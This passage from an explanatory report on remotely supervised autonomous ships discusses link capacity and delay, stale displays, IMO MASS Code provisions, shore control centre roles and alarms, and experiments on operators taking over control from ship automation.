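| 128 kbps | Commands, telemetry and radar; one still picture of 50 kilobytes about every 20 seconds |
| 2 kbps | Commands and confirmations, with the ship's position, speed and heading |

Commands and confirmations need about one part in 9,000 of the full bandwidth budget, so giving them priority leaves almost all of it for other data. Without a ranking, they may wait behind video that nobody is watching. Bokern and colleagues cited the dropped LTE connection as a reason to rank messages, a feature that is in the guidelines but was not yet in their test system. The ranking of the cameras should change during the voyage, with priority for the forward view in a channel and for the view of the quay when berthing.

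Low capacity also adds delay. The time a message takes to arrive is the link's delay plus the message's size divided by the link's capacity. A 100-byte rudder command takes only 6 milliseconds to send on a 128 kbps link, on top of the link's delay. A radar image of the size MUNIN assumed, about 2.5 megabits, would take 20 seconds even if nothing else were using the link. In that time, a ship at 12 knots would move more than 120 metres.

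### Why monitoring tolerates delay and steering may not

Under supervisory control, the ship corrects its own rudder many times a minute without relying on the link. The operator judges things that change slowly, such as whether the ship is leaving enough room for a vessel it will pass in 16 minutes. For these judgements, a picture that is two seconds old is nearly as useful as a live one.

Under direct control, every correction has to cross the link. If a ship is turning at 30 degrees a minute and the operator wants to stop the turn on a particular heading, each second between the measurement and the ship's response lets the ship turn another half a degree. A 1.2-second delay adds only 0.6 degrees, but a ten-second delay adds five. An operator who sees no response may also apply more rudder and then have to undo it, leaving the ship swinging from side to side. Margins are smaller still near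 a quay, where a ship closing at 0.3 metres per second moves 30 centimetres for every second of delay.

People who drive land vehicles remotely start to perform worse when the delay reaches a few tenths of a second. Most ships respond much more slowly than cars, so Rødseth and Kvamstad thought a delay of a few seconds would usually be acceptable, as long as the ship itself handled anything that needed a faster response.

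*Development of Telexistence on a Ship by Using Satellite Communication* (2017) describes a remote steering system that takes the communication delay into account, and a test of it on a real ship at sea. The ship completed a 20-degree change of course within 60 seconds and overshot by less than one degree (5%). Changing course on request is easier than avoiding traffic, though, because other vessels' movements don't matter.

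*Estimating Critical Latency Affecting Ship’s Collision in Re-Mote Maneuvering of Autonomous Ships* (2021) used a simulated cargo ship 171.8 metres long to find the critical delay at which remote manoeuvring ended in a collision. The average ranged from 0.2 to 8.53 minutes depending on the rudder angle, and from 0.2 to 12.74 minutes depending on speed. The shortest of these, 12 seconds, is far longer than the usual delay on any of the networks above but quite possible in an outage. The range is so wide that a single limit for all situations would be either needlessly strict in open water or too lax where there is little room to manoeuvre.

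### Old data on the screen

A display that stops receiving data may keep showing the last image or position it received. On a quiet sea, a frozen image looks much like a live one. The operator may still see a clear channel and a ship on its planned track long after the channel is no longer clear and the ship has left its track.

Reitz et al. discuss two measures that help describe the problem. The *age of information* is the time since the ship generated the last update the centre received. The *age of incorrect information* is zero while the centre's picture is accurate enough, and grows while the picture is wrong. Suppose the last update is 30 seconds old and shows a ferry on a steady course. If the ferry has held that course, the centre can work out its position and the age of incorrect information is still zero. If the ferry turned five seconds after the update, the picture has been wrong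 for about 25 seconds.

An operator can read the age of information from a timestamp if the clocks on ship and shore agree. But nobody ashore can calculate the age of incorrect information without knowing what the ship did. The ship's software can estimate it more closely by comparing the last update it sent with what the sensors now detect. Reitz et al. therefore propose that ships send an update when something changes significantly, which would also save capacity. Earlier calculations for AIS messages received by satellite, based on real ship positions, suggest that this works much better than sending at fixed intervals, but the proposal for autonomous ships is still a concept and has not been tested.

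A drawback of the proposal is that silence could mean either that nothing has changed or that the link has failed. A short "still connected" message every second would distinguish the two cases. At 20 bytes, it would need 160 bits per second, which fits even on MUNIN's smallest channel.

The IMO wants remote operators to know the status of the connection at their control station. Operators need this information, but a camera can freeze while the connection is still working. A safer display would also show the age of each image and track, and grey out or remove anything too old to use.

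People are slow to doubt a display that looks plausible. Palbar Misas, Hopcraft and Tam (2022), in *Future of Maritime Autonomy*, put 60 navigation students, in small groups, through a bridge simulation in which the displayed position gradually became wrong. They took eight minutes on average to notice, although the radar picture no longer matched the coastline on the chart. Experienced officers might have been quicker, and a wrong position differs somewhat from a frozen one. But the students could check the position against the radar. When a whole link freezes, every display it feeds stops at the same moment, and the old pictures still match one another.

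### What chapter 17 of the MASS Code asks for

In the Code's chapter on connectivity, IMO asks for a connection good enough for safe operation and leaves the company to set requirements for each phase of the voyage and each mode of operation. The chapter contains no numerical limits on latency or data rate. This is sensible given how much the needs vary, but an outsider can learn little about how good a link is from knowing that it complies with the Code.

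The most demanding provision is that the link should keep its capacity after any single failure. If a ship needs six cameras to enter port under direct control, a 128 kbps backup does not meet this provision. The company could install a second large link or plan the port entry so that fewer cameras are enough. On an ocean passage under supervisory control, the same small backup might be adequate. IMO bases further backup on the risk assessment. The concept of operations, the document that describes the ship and how it will operate, has to include the ranking of data.

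The company also has to monitor the link against its stated requirements and have measures ready for when it degrades or fails, including a fallback state where necessary. Someone must therefore decide how long the link can be silent before it counts as lost. A one-second limit would have set off repeated false alarms on the poorer 5G network in Kiel, while a five-minute limit could let a ship at 12 knots travel a nautical mile before reacting.

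How a ship should react to losing the link depends on who was in control. A ship that was already steering itself may be able to carry on, but a ship under direct control has nobody steering it, so its automation must take over at once or put it in a fallback state. The centre needs to know the planned reaction in advance, because it can't get this information from the ship after the link fails and may have to warn others nearby.

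MUNIN also planned for the case where the main links stayed down. A boarding team would approach the ship and control it over a separate radio channel, which would have a range of about 2 kilometres and need only 2 kbps. The channel required a delay of 50 milliseconds, much shorter than on the other links, because the team would be manoeuvring beside the ship.

### Security of the centre and the link

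IMO requires that data sent over the link be protected and shown to come from an authorised sender. Encryption does not necessarily slow the controls. In the 5G harbour trial, requests took 283 milliseconds with or without an encrypted tunnel.

These measures protect the path between ship and centre, but they are of little use if an intruder has gained control of the centre, because every order would then come from a sender that the ships have good reason to trust. A compromised centre can affect every ship it serves, even those whose own equipment is sound, so an assessment of one ship and its antenna would miss the danger.

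The IMO Code calls for early detection of a breach at the centre and a separate mechanism that can safely isolate the centre and shut down its communications and control. Each ship then enters a fallback state until it has a secure connection to a secure centre, or another location takes control. That location may be a second centre or, if people are aboard, the ship's own bridge. The first centre may reconnect only after checks confirm that it is secure. The ship's security plan has to set out where control will go and how communication will resume.

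The mechanism that isolates a shore control centre has to be separate from it, because an intruder who controls the centre could also control an off switch inside it. Isolation also carries a risk, since a false alarm would take shore support away from every ship at once, perhaps while one of them is in a narrow channel. A second centre reduces that risk only if it has spare staff and link capacity and, like a backup link, is independent of the first. If both centres use the same login system or receive the same software updates, one breach may disable them both.

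## How operators ashore monitor a ship

The hard part of supervising a ship from shore is using screens and loudspeakers to notice when it needs help and work out what is wrong.

### Who does what in the centre

*Final Report Shore Control Centre* (MacKinnon, Man and Baldauf, 2015) describes four roles in MUNIN's planned centre. The operator, who has a navigator's background, monitors the ships and deals with simple problems at the workstation. The supervisor shares out the work and calls in help when an operator asks for it, but does not run a ship. The engineer knows the machinery and advises on faults. The captain, who corresponds to the master in the MASS Code, is legally responsible for the ships and makes the final decision.

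If a fuel injection pump develops a fault, the operator sees a yellow flag, acknowledges it and asks the supervisor for help. The supervisor calls the engineer, who analyses the fault, plans the maintenance and makes a recommendation to the captain. The captain decides, and the operator carries out the decision. If a problem requires precise steering by hand, the operator and the captain move to a separate "situation handling room" with a joystick and a projected chart.

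On a conventional ship, a captain who hurries to the bridge has usually been aboard for weeks and has felt the weather getting worse. In a shore control centre, the captain may know nothing about what has happened on the ship that day until the supervisor calls. IMO wants the master to receive alerts at all times, whichever workstation handles them, but an alert may not show what led up to the problem.

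### A watch from start to end

Companies will organise watches differently, but MUNIN's design and IMO's provisions suggest how an ordinary one might go.

A watch handover begins with a briefing from the outgoing operator, who explains where the ship is, what traffic and weather lie ahead, which equipment is out of order, how well the link has been working and what is due to happen next. IMO wants the incoming operator to have enough time to build situational awareness, and to be fully familiar with the ship and the centre, before taking responsibility. The company therefore has to plan for some overlap between watches.

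The new operator then checks at the workstation that the ship is following the voyage plan the master approved, that the radar picture and the satellite position agree, and that the main and backup links both work. The operator also makes sure the alarms are audible and checks which functions the workstation can control. These checks take a few minutes and can catch faults that would otherwise be discovered in an emergency.

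In the MUNIN project, an operator had a dashboard for each ship, with 145 items of information that six nautical officers had helped to identify. The dashboard sorted the items into nine groups, including sailing, observations and security. Each group had a flag, which was green if all was well, yellow if something needed attention and red if the situation was critical. An operator with six ships could therefore scan 54 flags instead of 870 items. If all goes to plan, the operator does nothing but monitor all day, and boredom can slow reactions. IMO asks for watchkeeping duties that keep people attentive but leaves the method to the company.

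When an alert sounds, the operator silences it, opens the group with the coloured flag and looks for the cause. Sometimes the ship is already dealing with the problem. In one MUNIN scenario, the unmanned ship gave way to another vessel by itself, and the operator only had to watch until the two were clear of each other.

Radio calls interrupt the monitoring. Another ship's crew may call on VHF, the short-range radio crews use to talk to other ships and to ports, to ask what the unmanned ship will do next. Before a port call, MUNIN's captain would radio the boarding crew with an arrival time and a meeting place. Ferry professionals interviewed for *Human Factors Challenges in Future Remote Operations for Electrified Short-Sea Ro-Ro Ferries* (Man and Persson, 2026) thought operators ashore might also have to deal with port authorities, equipment suppliers and the emergency services. The captain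 on board now does much of that work.

The system logs data and commands automatically, but the operator still has to write down what no sensor records, such as what a fishing skipper promised over the radio, or why it seemed safe to leave a yellow alert until morning. At the end of the watch, the operator uses these notes to brief the next one. A silenced but unresolved alert is easy to forget during the handover because it no longer sounds.

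### Ship sense and its substitutes

Ship sense is a seafarer's feel for how a ship is moving and responding. *Seeking Harmony in Shore-based Unmanned Ship Handling* (Man, Lundh and Porathe, 2021) describes it as a gut feeling that draws on seeing the waves, hearing the wind and the engine, and feeling the ship pitch, heave and vibrate. When a ship passes close to the side of a channel, for instance, the water pressure between hull and bank drops and pulls the stern sideways. An officer who feels the ship begin to swing can slow down or adjust the turn without searching the instruments for the cause.

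While MUNIN was still running, Man and colleagues held a two-hour focus group on the subject with ten students training as master mariners. The students said that the body reacts faster than the instruments, and that feeling the ship's motion helped keep their stress down. They expected an operator ashore to receive more information but find it harder to pick out what mattered, and perhaps to become too relaxed. They had spent an average of 16.5 months at sea, none of them as an officer, and were guessing about a workplace that did not yet exist. The researchers acknowledged that the students might see unmanned ships as a threat to their careers.

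Engineers also use ship sense in the engine room. They told Man and Persson that they rely on abnormal sounds, and on smells such as burning insulation, to catch faults before an alarm goes off.

Designers can replace some of these cues, though each substitute leaves something out.

| Cue on board | Possible substitute ashore | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| The view from the bridge | Camera video on a panoramic display | Anything the cameras do not cover or cannot resolve |
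| Rolling, pitching and slamming | Readings from motion sensors, or a moving platform | With readings, the physical sensation; with a platform, the motion of every other ship |
| Wind and engine noise | Microphones and loudspeakers | Sounds too far from a microphone |
| Vibration | Vibration sensors, or controls that vibrate | Vibration in parts of the ship without a sensor |
| Smell and heat | Smoke and gas detectors, thermal cameras | Smells that no detector recognises |

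Researchers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) combined several substitutes in a workstation called Prometheus. Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Situation awareness by design* describes seven rounds of design, which drew on operators' feedback, usability tests and biometric measurements. Early versions included a single screen in a van. The team later built a cockpit with a 225-degree display, directional sound and haptic (touch) feedback, and tested it with milliAmpere1, one of two electric passenger ferries that NTNU uses for research. *NTNU Shore Control Lab* (Alsos, Veitch and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulator at the university in which researchers can put operators under stress without endangering passengers.

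According to Ocean Autonomy Cluster, an industry group, the panoramic view, sound and feedback substantially improved situational awareness and reduced mental load. Its account omits the number of participants and the size of either effect, and does not separate the effect of the wide view from that of the sound. A small urban ferry is also a favourable case for such a cockpit, because the operator monitors only one vessel. An operator immersed in the sights and sounds of one ship may find it harder to notice trouble on five others.

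### What happened when MUNIN tried its centre

MUNIN tested its prototype in three sessions, two of them at a simulation centre in Warnemünde, Germany, in September 2014 and February 2015, and one at Chalmers in May 2015. Man, Lundh and colleagues (2015), in *From desk to field*, give a detailed account of a two-day trial with four master mariners and one ship engineer. The five had spent between 3 and 18 years at sea. They received about two hours of introduction and an hour of individual instruction and practice, then took turns as operator and captain, with the engineer in her own role. A member of the project played the supervisor. There were five scenarios:

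- An injection pump fails, and the operator receives a yellow alert.
- Water overflows in the engine system, again with a yellow alert.
- Another ship fails to give way as the collision regulations require, and a red alert appears.
- Heavy weather causes a yellow alert and then a red one, and the software that should find a better route fails.
- The operator and captain arrange to meet the boarding crew, take the ship through a channel to an anchorage and hand it over.

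In this trial, the researchers observed and filmed the participants, encouraged them to think aloud, interviewed them after each scenario and looked for recurring problems. They did not score situational awareness. Their methods are good for finding out why someone missed an alarm, but provide little evidence of how often that would happen.

One operator missed an alarm while handling several tasks, and a participant said they would probably miss alarms that made no sound. Other alarms came too late for operators to react comfortably. Man and colleagues attributed this to thresholds that might suit a crew on board, who already have a feel for the situation, better than people ashore, who have to develop one. The participants also wanted video and sound from the ship so they could check what an alert meant.

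Some of the problems were organisational. In the collision scenario, the operator thought he could manage alone and later admitted, "I called the captain late." He had no rule for when he must ask for help. The captain then had to catch up through conversation and shared screens, although he was supposed to make the final decision. When there was an engine fault, the operator soon realised he lacked the expertise and asked for the engineer.

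Man and colleagues concluded that a shore control centre should not simply copy a ship's bridge, and that its alarms should indicate where a situation is heading. Suppose a bearing's temperature is 70 degrees and rising by one degree a minute, and the alarm threshold is 90. An ordinary alarm would sound after 20 minutes, while one that sounds when the bearing is on course to reach 90 within 15 minutes would sound after five. The drawback is more false alarms, since many rises level off by themselves.

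A trial with five operators can show that a problem exists, but not how common it is or that there are no others. If a design flaw affects one operator in five, there is a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that a test with five operators will miss it. Each scenario in this trial had only one operator, so the chance of missing such a flaw in any one scenario was 80%. Some of the software was also unfinished, which makes it hard to tell whether a problem came from the design itself or from the prototype.

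The project's final report is more positive. MacKinnon and colleagues list five hypotheses about the centre and mark four as "not declined", meaning the tests had not refuted them. One was that an operator has enough time to grasp the situation and take evasive action when another ship is, for example, four nautical miles away. Two ships approaching head-on at 12 knots each would close that distance in ten minutes. This finding fits poorly with the late call to the captain and the complaints about time.

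The fifth hypothesis was that one operator can monitor six ships even when two events happen at once. The Chalmers session tested this with several yellow alerts, several red ones or a mixture, on one ship or two, while distractions such as radio calls competed for the operator's attention. This time the participants rated their situational awareness on ten scales. Concentration scored highest and the number of changing factors lowest, and the participants generally coped by setting priorities. MacKinnon and colleagues nevertheless called the result inconclusive because they had analysed only some of the data. Self-ratings can also be too high, because people who have missed something don't know to mark themselves down.

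MUNIN's tests of steering by hand went less well. The centre's support system ran a fast simulation of the ship and drew its predicted track on the chart, so that the operator could see where a manoeuvre would lead. The project hypothesised that this would allow safe, exact manoeuvring despite a two-second satellite delay. Experienced navigators completed some tests successfully, but the project rejected the hypothesis. The main reasons it gave were that the operators had not had a proper chance to learn how the ship handled and that the system had too few functions.

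It is unclear how much the delay contributed. The project left the satellite delay for a later evaluation, but the simulator already had a delay of about two seconds because it updated only once a second. MacKinnon and colleagues suggested adding a three-dimensional view to give operators more of a sense of being aboard. They rated both the dashboard and the manoeuvring system at technology readiness level 3 out of 9, meaning a proof of concept in the laboratory.

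### Alerts and the control station

A decade later, Man and Persson visited electric and hybrid ferries, remote operation facilities and related workplaces, mostly in the Nordic countries. They gathered the views of 44 professionals, 27 from navigation and 17 from engineering or other technical work. On one ferry, engineers estimated that nearly half of all alarms were false, mainly because of faulty battery sensors. On another, a blackout could set off hundreds of alarms at once. Crews had also seen automation change mode without warning during a critical approach to port.

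Workstations at one centre had up to 13 screens, for subsystems that worked in different ways. A link failed during one of the researchers' visits. An electric ferry adds to the engineer's work, because someone has to monitor the battery and coordinate charging within a short stop. The interviews are useful because they cover real ships and include engineers as well as navigators, but the numbers are examples, not industry averages. Many remote centres are still being developed, so some of the participants' concerns were predictions.

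Under an IMO rule aimed at such floods of alarms, one situation should produce no more than one alert where practicable. In a blackout, the operator would see a single alert for the loss of power, with the failed pumps and fans listed underneath. The rule builds on an older IMO standard for ships' bridges, intended to help the crew concentrate on operating the ship safely and identify abnormal situations immediately.

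To group alarms, the software has to identify which ones share a cause. If a fire breaks out during the blackout and the software files the smoke alarm under "loss of power", it hides the most important alarm. "Where practicable" is therefore a sensible qualification, and designers should keep an alarm separate if they are unsure of its cause.

Under the Code, an alert should also give the operator enough information to understand the consequences and choose a response. Its sound should lead the operator to the workstation responsible for the problem, which should be the only place where anyone can silence or acknowledge the alert. Other workstations may display it and should show what the responsible operator has done. These rules make it harder for a colleague to silence an alarm in passing. Alerts from several ships need further sorting.

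IMO uses "control station" for the position, including its screens and furniture, from which people can monitor or control a ship's functions.

The operator must know the state of both the link to the ship and the control centre, since a power cut or software failure ashore can leave a working ship unattended. The IMO lists failures of the centre's power, workstations, software and communications among the conditions that call for an alert.

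It must also be clear which systems people can control, and from where. The concept of operations has to identify which functions run autonomously or remotely, who or what supervises each one, and from where. This can change during a voyage, so the operator needs to see the current arrangement on screen. MUNIN's dashboard used circles to show whether a ship was under autonomous, remote or manual onboard control, or in a fail-safe mode. Wherever people can control navigation, IMO wants a simple override that takes effect immediately and is independent of the system it overrides.

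Finally, the operator needs warning when the ship is reaching its limits. The Code's examples include alerts when a critical system has left or is about to leave its operational design domain, when the ship enters or needs to enter a fallback state, and when the ship has left its operational envelope but cannot reach a fallback state. An alert that a system is about to leave its design domain gives the operator some of the time that MUNIN's participants lacked.

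### Showing more or showing less

Operators ashore miss much of what a crew sees and hears, so it seems natural to give them as much data as the link can carry. A sparse display may also leave out something important that its designers thought unimportant. But a person can attend to only a few things at once, and an operator watching 13 screens could easily overlook an important reading.

*Advancing maritime technology* (2024) describes an experiment that compared the two approaches for engine-room monitoring. Sixteen marine engineers, with an average of about four years at sea, used two displays that grouped readings by machinery. The full display showed every reading, while the sparse display showed only the most important ones unless the engineers clicked to see the rest. Each engineer completed four 9.5-minute runs, and each run included two faults that lasted two minutes each. The researchers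 regularly blanked the screen and asked the engineers about individual readings and whether the machinery was working properly.

Every fault changed at least one reading that both displays showed, so an engineer could detect any of the faults without clicking. A leaking air cooler, for example, changed the air temperature, which was on both displays, and the amount of drained water, which the sparse display showed only after a click.

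In the two easier runs, situational awareness and fault detection did not differ significantly between the displays. In the two harder runs, the engineers understood the state of the machinery better with the full display (p = 0.013) and found the task less demanding (p = 0.014). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the displays were equally good. The engineers also detected both faults, a worn cooling-water pump and a blocked turbocharger filter, faster and more often with the full display.

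The researchers think the clicking caused much of the problem. They had expected the engineers to open the extra readings occasionally, but most clicked continually and concentrated on the area around the mouse pointer. In the easier runs, the sparse display did help the engineers remember exact readings. With the full display, they remembered the numbers less well but still noticed that something had changed, which matters more on a watch.

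This is decent evidence against hiding readings behind a click, but weaker evidence for showing everything, because the experiment did not include a sparse display without the extra clicks. The full display covered one engine room and fitted on a 14-inch screen, and nine of the engineers thought the amount of information was about right. They might have answered differently with six ships. The runs were also short, the engineers took part over Zoom, and with so many statistical comparisons, a few of the weaker results could be due to chance.

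The best amount of information probably depends on the task. Flags suit an operator scanning several healthy ships, while an engineer looking for a fault needs the readings behind the flags, and someone steering by hand needs a wide view. The display could change with the task and open the relevant readings when a fault begins, so the operator would not have to click through to them. But the operator would then depend on the software to select the right readings, and it would be most likely to show the wrong ones when its designers had not foreseen the fault.

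## How an operator takes over from the ship's automation

In a takeover, an operator who has only been monitoring the ship has to start making decisions for it, usually within minutes and sometimes within seconds. If the ship sends no alert, the operator also has to notice the problem, while every indicator on the dashboard may still be green.

### From the first alert to the handback

Suppose a cargo ship is steering itself across a bay at night. Two fishing boats ahead change course, and the ship's planning software can no longer find a manoeuvre that keeps a safe distance from both. The operator's takeover has eight steps, any of which can fail.

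1. **The ship detects the limit.** The software finds no acceptable manoeuvre. It won't detect the limit if the tracker has dropped one of the boats, or if the designers never foresaw the situation.
2. **The ship alerts the centre.** A message crosses the link and sets off an alarm. The link may be down, or the alarm may come too late to be of much use.
3. **The operator notices.** An operator who is on the radio, or who has already silenced a dozen false alarms that night, may take a minute or more to react.
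4. **The operator understands.** He or she has to work out where both boats are heading, what the ship is doing and why the software needs help. It is easy to concentrate on one boat and forget the other.
5. **The operator decides.** Changing one of the software's limits may be enough, or the ship may already be doing the right thing, in which case steering by hand would spoil it. The operator may also hesitate, or wait too long for the captain's opinion.
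6. **The operator takes control.** A switch changes the mode and the ship confirms the change. The operator might select the wrong ship, or believe that the mode has changed when it has not.
7. **The operator acts.** A large ship answers the rudder slowly, and someone without a feel for it may turn too little or too much.
8. **The operator hands back.** Once the boats are clear, the operator checks that the ship is inside its operational envelope and returns it to autonomous navigation. If the old route still leads through the fishing boats, the ship may turn straight back towards them.

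The first step depends on which situations the designers thought of, and even experienced seafarers may not list them all. In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues surveyed 47 master mariners about occasions when a junior officer had called them to the bridge. The usual reasons were the threat of a collision, technical faults, heavy traffic and bad weather. Fire came up only when the researchers asked about the most stressful call, so a designer who asked only about the usual reasons would have missed it.

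### How much time the operator has

The operator's time to think is whatever remains after the ship and the equipment have taken their share:

time to understand and decide = warning before closest approach − time for the manoeuvre − delay of the alert and the link

In the earlier crossing example, an alert halfway through the available time comes 8 minutes before closest approach. If the manoeuvre takes 4 minutes and the alert and the link use 10 seconds, the operator has 3 minutes 50 seconds. The table shows how quickly that time changes. All its numbers are illustrative.

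| Situation | Warning | Alert and link | Manoeuvre | Time to understand and decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 8 min | 10 s | 4 min | 3 min 50 s |
| The link needs a minute to switch to its backup | 8 min | 1 min 10 s | 4 min | 2 min 50 s |
| The alert comes two minutes later | 6 min | 10 s | 4 min | 1 min 50 s |
| The ship is slower to turn | 8 min | 10 s | 6 min | 1 min 50 s |
| The alert is late and the ship is slow | 6 min | 10 s | 6 min | None; the manoeuvre starts 10 s too late |

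Cutting the warning by a quarter, from 8 minutes to 6, cuts the operator's thinking time by more than half. The operator must also notice the alarm, switch the mode and make any call to the captain in that time.

The masters in the survey had been in a similar position: they had not been watching the situation when they were called, and had to understand it and take charge. In their most stressful calls, they had an average of 8.1 minutes, almost exactly the warning time in the example, and needed 3.1 minutes to reach the bridge and grasp what was happening. Under the example's time budget, that would leave about 45 seconds to decide.

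Nine of the 47 masters said they needed 5 minutes in an emergency, which is longer than the average and would overrun the time budget by more than a minute. The longest answer was 10 minutes. A container ship at 18 knots covers 1.5 nautical miles in 5 minutes. More experienced masters did not report shorter times.

A small group of volunteers gave these figures from memory. The figures include the time taken to walk to the bridge, which an operator already at a workstation wouldn't need. But a master who arrives on the bridge can look out of the window and question the officer who called, so it is hard to tell whether an operator ashore would need more time or less.

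### The ironies of automation

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation", mainly with industrial plants in mind. She observed that designers automate a job because people make mistakes, but leave people to do whatever the designers could not work out how to automate. MUNIN argued for a shore control centre on the grounds that people could handle the rare and very difficult cases, which fits this description.

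Automation also takes away the practice that would prepare people for those cases. An officer who steers every day learns how the ship responds and keeps track of the traffic, while an operator who only watches gradually loses the skill and has to work out the traffic situation from scratch when the alarm sounds. Lynch, in *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, adds that the loss of physical cues will make operators ashore more dependent on the technology. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, in which operators have to step in least often, may require the most spending on training.

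Based on MUNIN's figures, an operator would receive an unplanned call about once in 20 shifts. If better software reduced the calls to a tenth, they would come once in 200 shifts, or roughly once in a working year. The easy calls would probably disappear first, so the remaining ones would be harder on average.

Better automation can still make ships safer despite these problems. If operators mishandle 5% of calls today, and lack of practice raises that to 20% after the tenfold improvement, the number of mishandled calls would still fall by 60%. However, the ironies mean that the benefit is smaller than the drop in calls suggests, and that an operator's record of quiet watches is poor evidence of readiness.

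Simulator training can replace some of the lost practice. IMO wants drills to include remote operators and asks for specialised emergency training. Operators could also steer by hand regularly in quiet waters, although this gives them little practice at handling unexpected events.

### An experiment with gamers and navigators

Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, tested which conditions make it harder to intervene. Thirty-two people supervised simulated autonomous ferries and had to step in twice. In the first event, the automation detected a critical situation and handed over control. In the other, the operator had to detect the situation and take over. The researchers varied five factors:

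- **Skillset:** gamers or navigators.
- **Monitoring time:** 5 or 30 minutes of passive watching.
- **Number of vessels:** one or three.
- **Available time:** a critical window of 20 or 60 seconds.
- **Decision support:** available or not.

Five factors with two settings each give 2⁵ = 32 combinations, the same as the number of participants. In a factorial design like this, every participant contributes to every comparison, so the researchers can study five factors without recruiting five separate groups.

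People performed worse with three vessels, with the shorter window and without decision support. Neither gamers nor navigators did better overall. The longer wait affected boredom but had only a minor effect on performance.

*Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024) gives detailed results on collision avoidance. It uses data from a larger experiment at NTNU's Shore Control Lab. This was almost certainly the experiment already described, since it had 32 participants and the same five factors under slightly different names. Sixteen participants held Norwegian navigation licences and 16 regularly played video games.

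The simulated vessel was milliAmpere2, an 8.4-metre passenger ferry designed to cross a 100-metre canal in Trondheim. While crossing at 3 knots, the ferry stopped to let a boat pass, as its designers intended. But stopping left it in the path of another boat doing about 5 knots. That boat set off from about 50 or 150 metres away and would hit the ferry 20 or 60 seconds later if the operator did nothing. To take over, the operator had to switch to manual control on a panel and then steer with a joystick.

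With 60 seconds, everyone took over before the moment of collision. The table shows the share who managed it with 20 seconds.

| | One ferry, light traffic | Three ferries, heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|
| With a warning | 100% | 75% |
| Without a warning | 75% | 0% |

Averaged over the other conditions, 38% of takeovers came too late when people had 20 seconds, and none did when they had 60. Without a warning, 31% were late, compared with 6% with a warning. Likewise, 31% were late with three ferries and 6% with one ferry. Statistical tests of takeover time gave p < 0.0001 for available time, p = 0.007 for the warning and p = 0.035 for the number of ferries and amount of traffic. The effect of available time may look stronger than it is, because people with 60 seconds can take 30 to react and still avoid the collision.

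Taking over in time did not guarantee an adequate takeover. Cheng and colleagues counted a takeover as adequate only if both boats were still more than about 15 metres away, the combined length of the ferry and one boat. Using a model, they estimated a 69% chance of an adequate takeover when the operator had 60 seconds and a 20% chance with 20 seconds. In three sessions, the collision happened after the operator had taken control.

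### What the experiment can and cannot settle

If the groups were equal, each figure in the table comes from only four people. Even if half of all operators could manage three ferries without a warning, all four people in a group would fail about 6% of the time. The zero success rate is therefore a sign of serious difficulty, but a poor estimate of how often operators would fail. With equal groups, the percentages also imply six collisions before takeover, but Cheng and colleagues mention ten elsewhere.

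The small sample matters most where the researchers found no difference. With 16 people in each group, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about one standard deviation, which is large. Gamers and navigators may therefore differ more than the result suggests. Their takeover times showed no sign of a difference (p = 0.99), but steering a small, nimble ferry with a joystick suits gamers unusually well. Participants did not have to negotiate with a pilot or predict how a loaded tanker would turn.

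Veitch, Alsos and Cheng (2023), in a preprint with the same title, reported that skill did matter in combination with the number of ferries and decision support, in favour of gamers, and that waiting time mattered in combination with time pressure. The summary of the published paper no longer includes these interactions. Caution about them is sensible because interactions need more data than simple comparisons.

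The finding on boredom also offers limited reassurance, because the longer wait in the experiment was only 30 minutes and a real watch lasts for hours. Bainbridge, citing older research on vigilance, wrote that even highly motivated people can keep their attention on a source where little happens for only about half an hour. Among the participants who took over, those who had waited 30 minutes kept a safe distance from both boats somewhat more often than those who had waited five, but this is more likely to be chance than a benefit of boredom.

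Several other features limit how far the results apply:

- The researchers made sure that participants could see and hear the takeover request, and told them to keep watching the screens. The results therefore leave out the operator who misses the alarm altogether.
- Heavy traffic always came with three ferries, so the experiment cannot separate the extra ferries from the extra boats. The effect of supervising several ships needs its own test.
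- Everyone met the handover before the takeover. Practice could have made the later event easier, or the earlier alert could have led people to wait for another one.
- Participants knew they were in a simulator, with no passengers to injure.

The exact times do not apply to larger vessels. A small ferry can stop within seconds, while a cargo ship may need minutes, so 60 seconds is ample in the canal but could be too short at sea. The way the difficulties combine probably does apply to larger vessels. With 20 seconds to respond, three in four people managed in time when they faced only the missing warning or only the extra workload, but nobody did when they faced both.

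### Warnings, advice and explanations

Decision support can warn the operator, recommend a manoeuvre or explain the automation's planned action. In the canal, a warning might be that two boats were on a collision course, and a recommendation might be to reverse towards the quay. An explanation might read, "Stopping for the boat on the left. No plan for the boat on the right." This would direct the operator to the part of the problem the software had not solved.

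The experiment provides decent evidence that warnings help operators take over faster. When operators were supervising three ferries and had 20 seconds to take over, the warning raised the share of timely takeovers from none to three-quarters. However, Cheng and colleagues found no significant effect on how far away the boats were when the operator took over. A warning may get operators to the controls sooner without helping them understand the situation better.

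In the survey by Wróbel and colleagues, masters judged the officer's handover effective in 27 of the 37 most stressful situations, but the alarms and messages from existing bridge equipment effective in only 18. An officer can explain what happened, what they have already tried and what looks odd. An operator ashore may have nobody to ask, so the display should supply as much of this information as possible. For example, it could replay the last two minutes at high speed and highlight what has changed.

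The operator also needs time to read. An explanation that takes 30 seconds to read uses about an eighth of the 3 minutes 50 seconds in the example, but is longer than the 20-second window in the canal. In a short emergency, one line of text and an arrow on the chart are better than a full account of the software's reasoning.

Support also creates the risk of over-reliance, in which people trust the software more than its reliability warrants and accept its output without checking it. The navigation students who took eight minutes to notice a false position had relied on it even though their radar contradicted it. The ferry experiment could not measure over-reliance because it only compared a correct warning with no warning. *Explainable AI for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)*, a review of 100 studies (Zhang and Xu, 2025), identifies both opaque decisions and poorly calibrated interaction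 between people and automation as barriers to safe use.

Operators can't easily judge how reliable the ship's software is at the moment of a takeover. Suppose the software recommends the right manoeuvre in 95% of all encounters, and an unaided operator would choose correctly in 90%. Following the software would then be better on average. But the software hands over control in the hardest encounters, where its recommendations might be right only 60% of the time. An operator who has seen good advice for months would therefore trust the software too much during a takeover.

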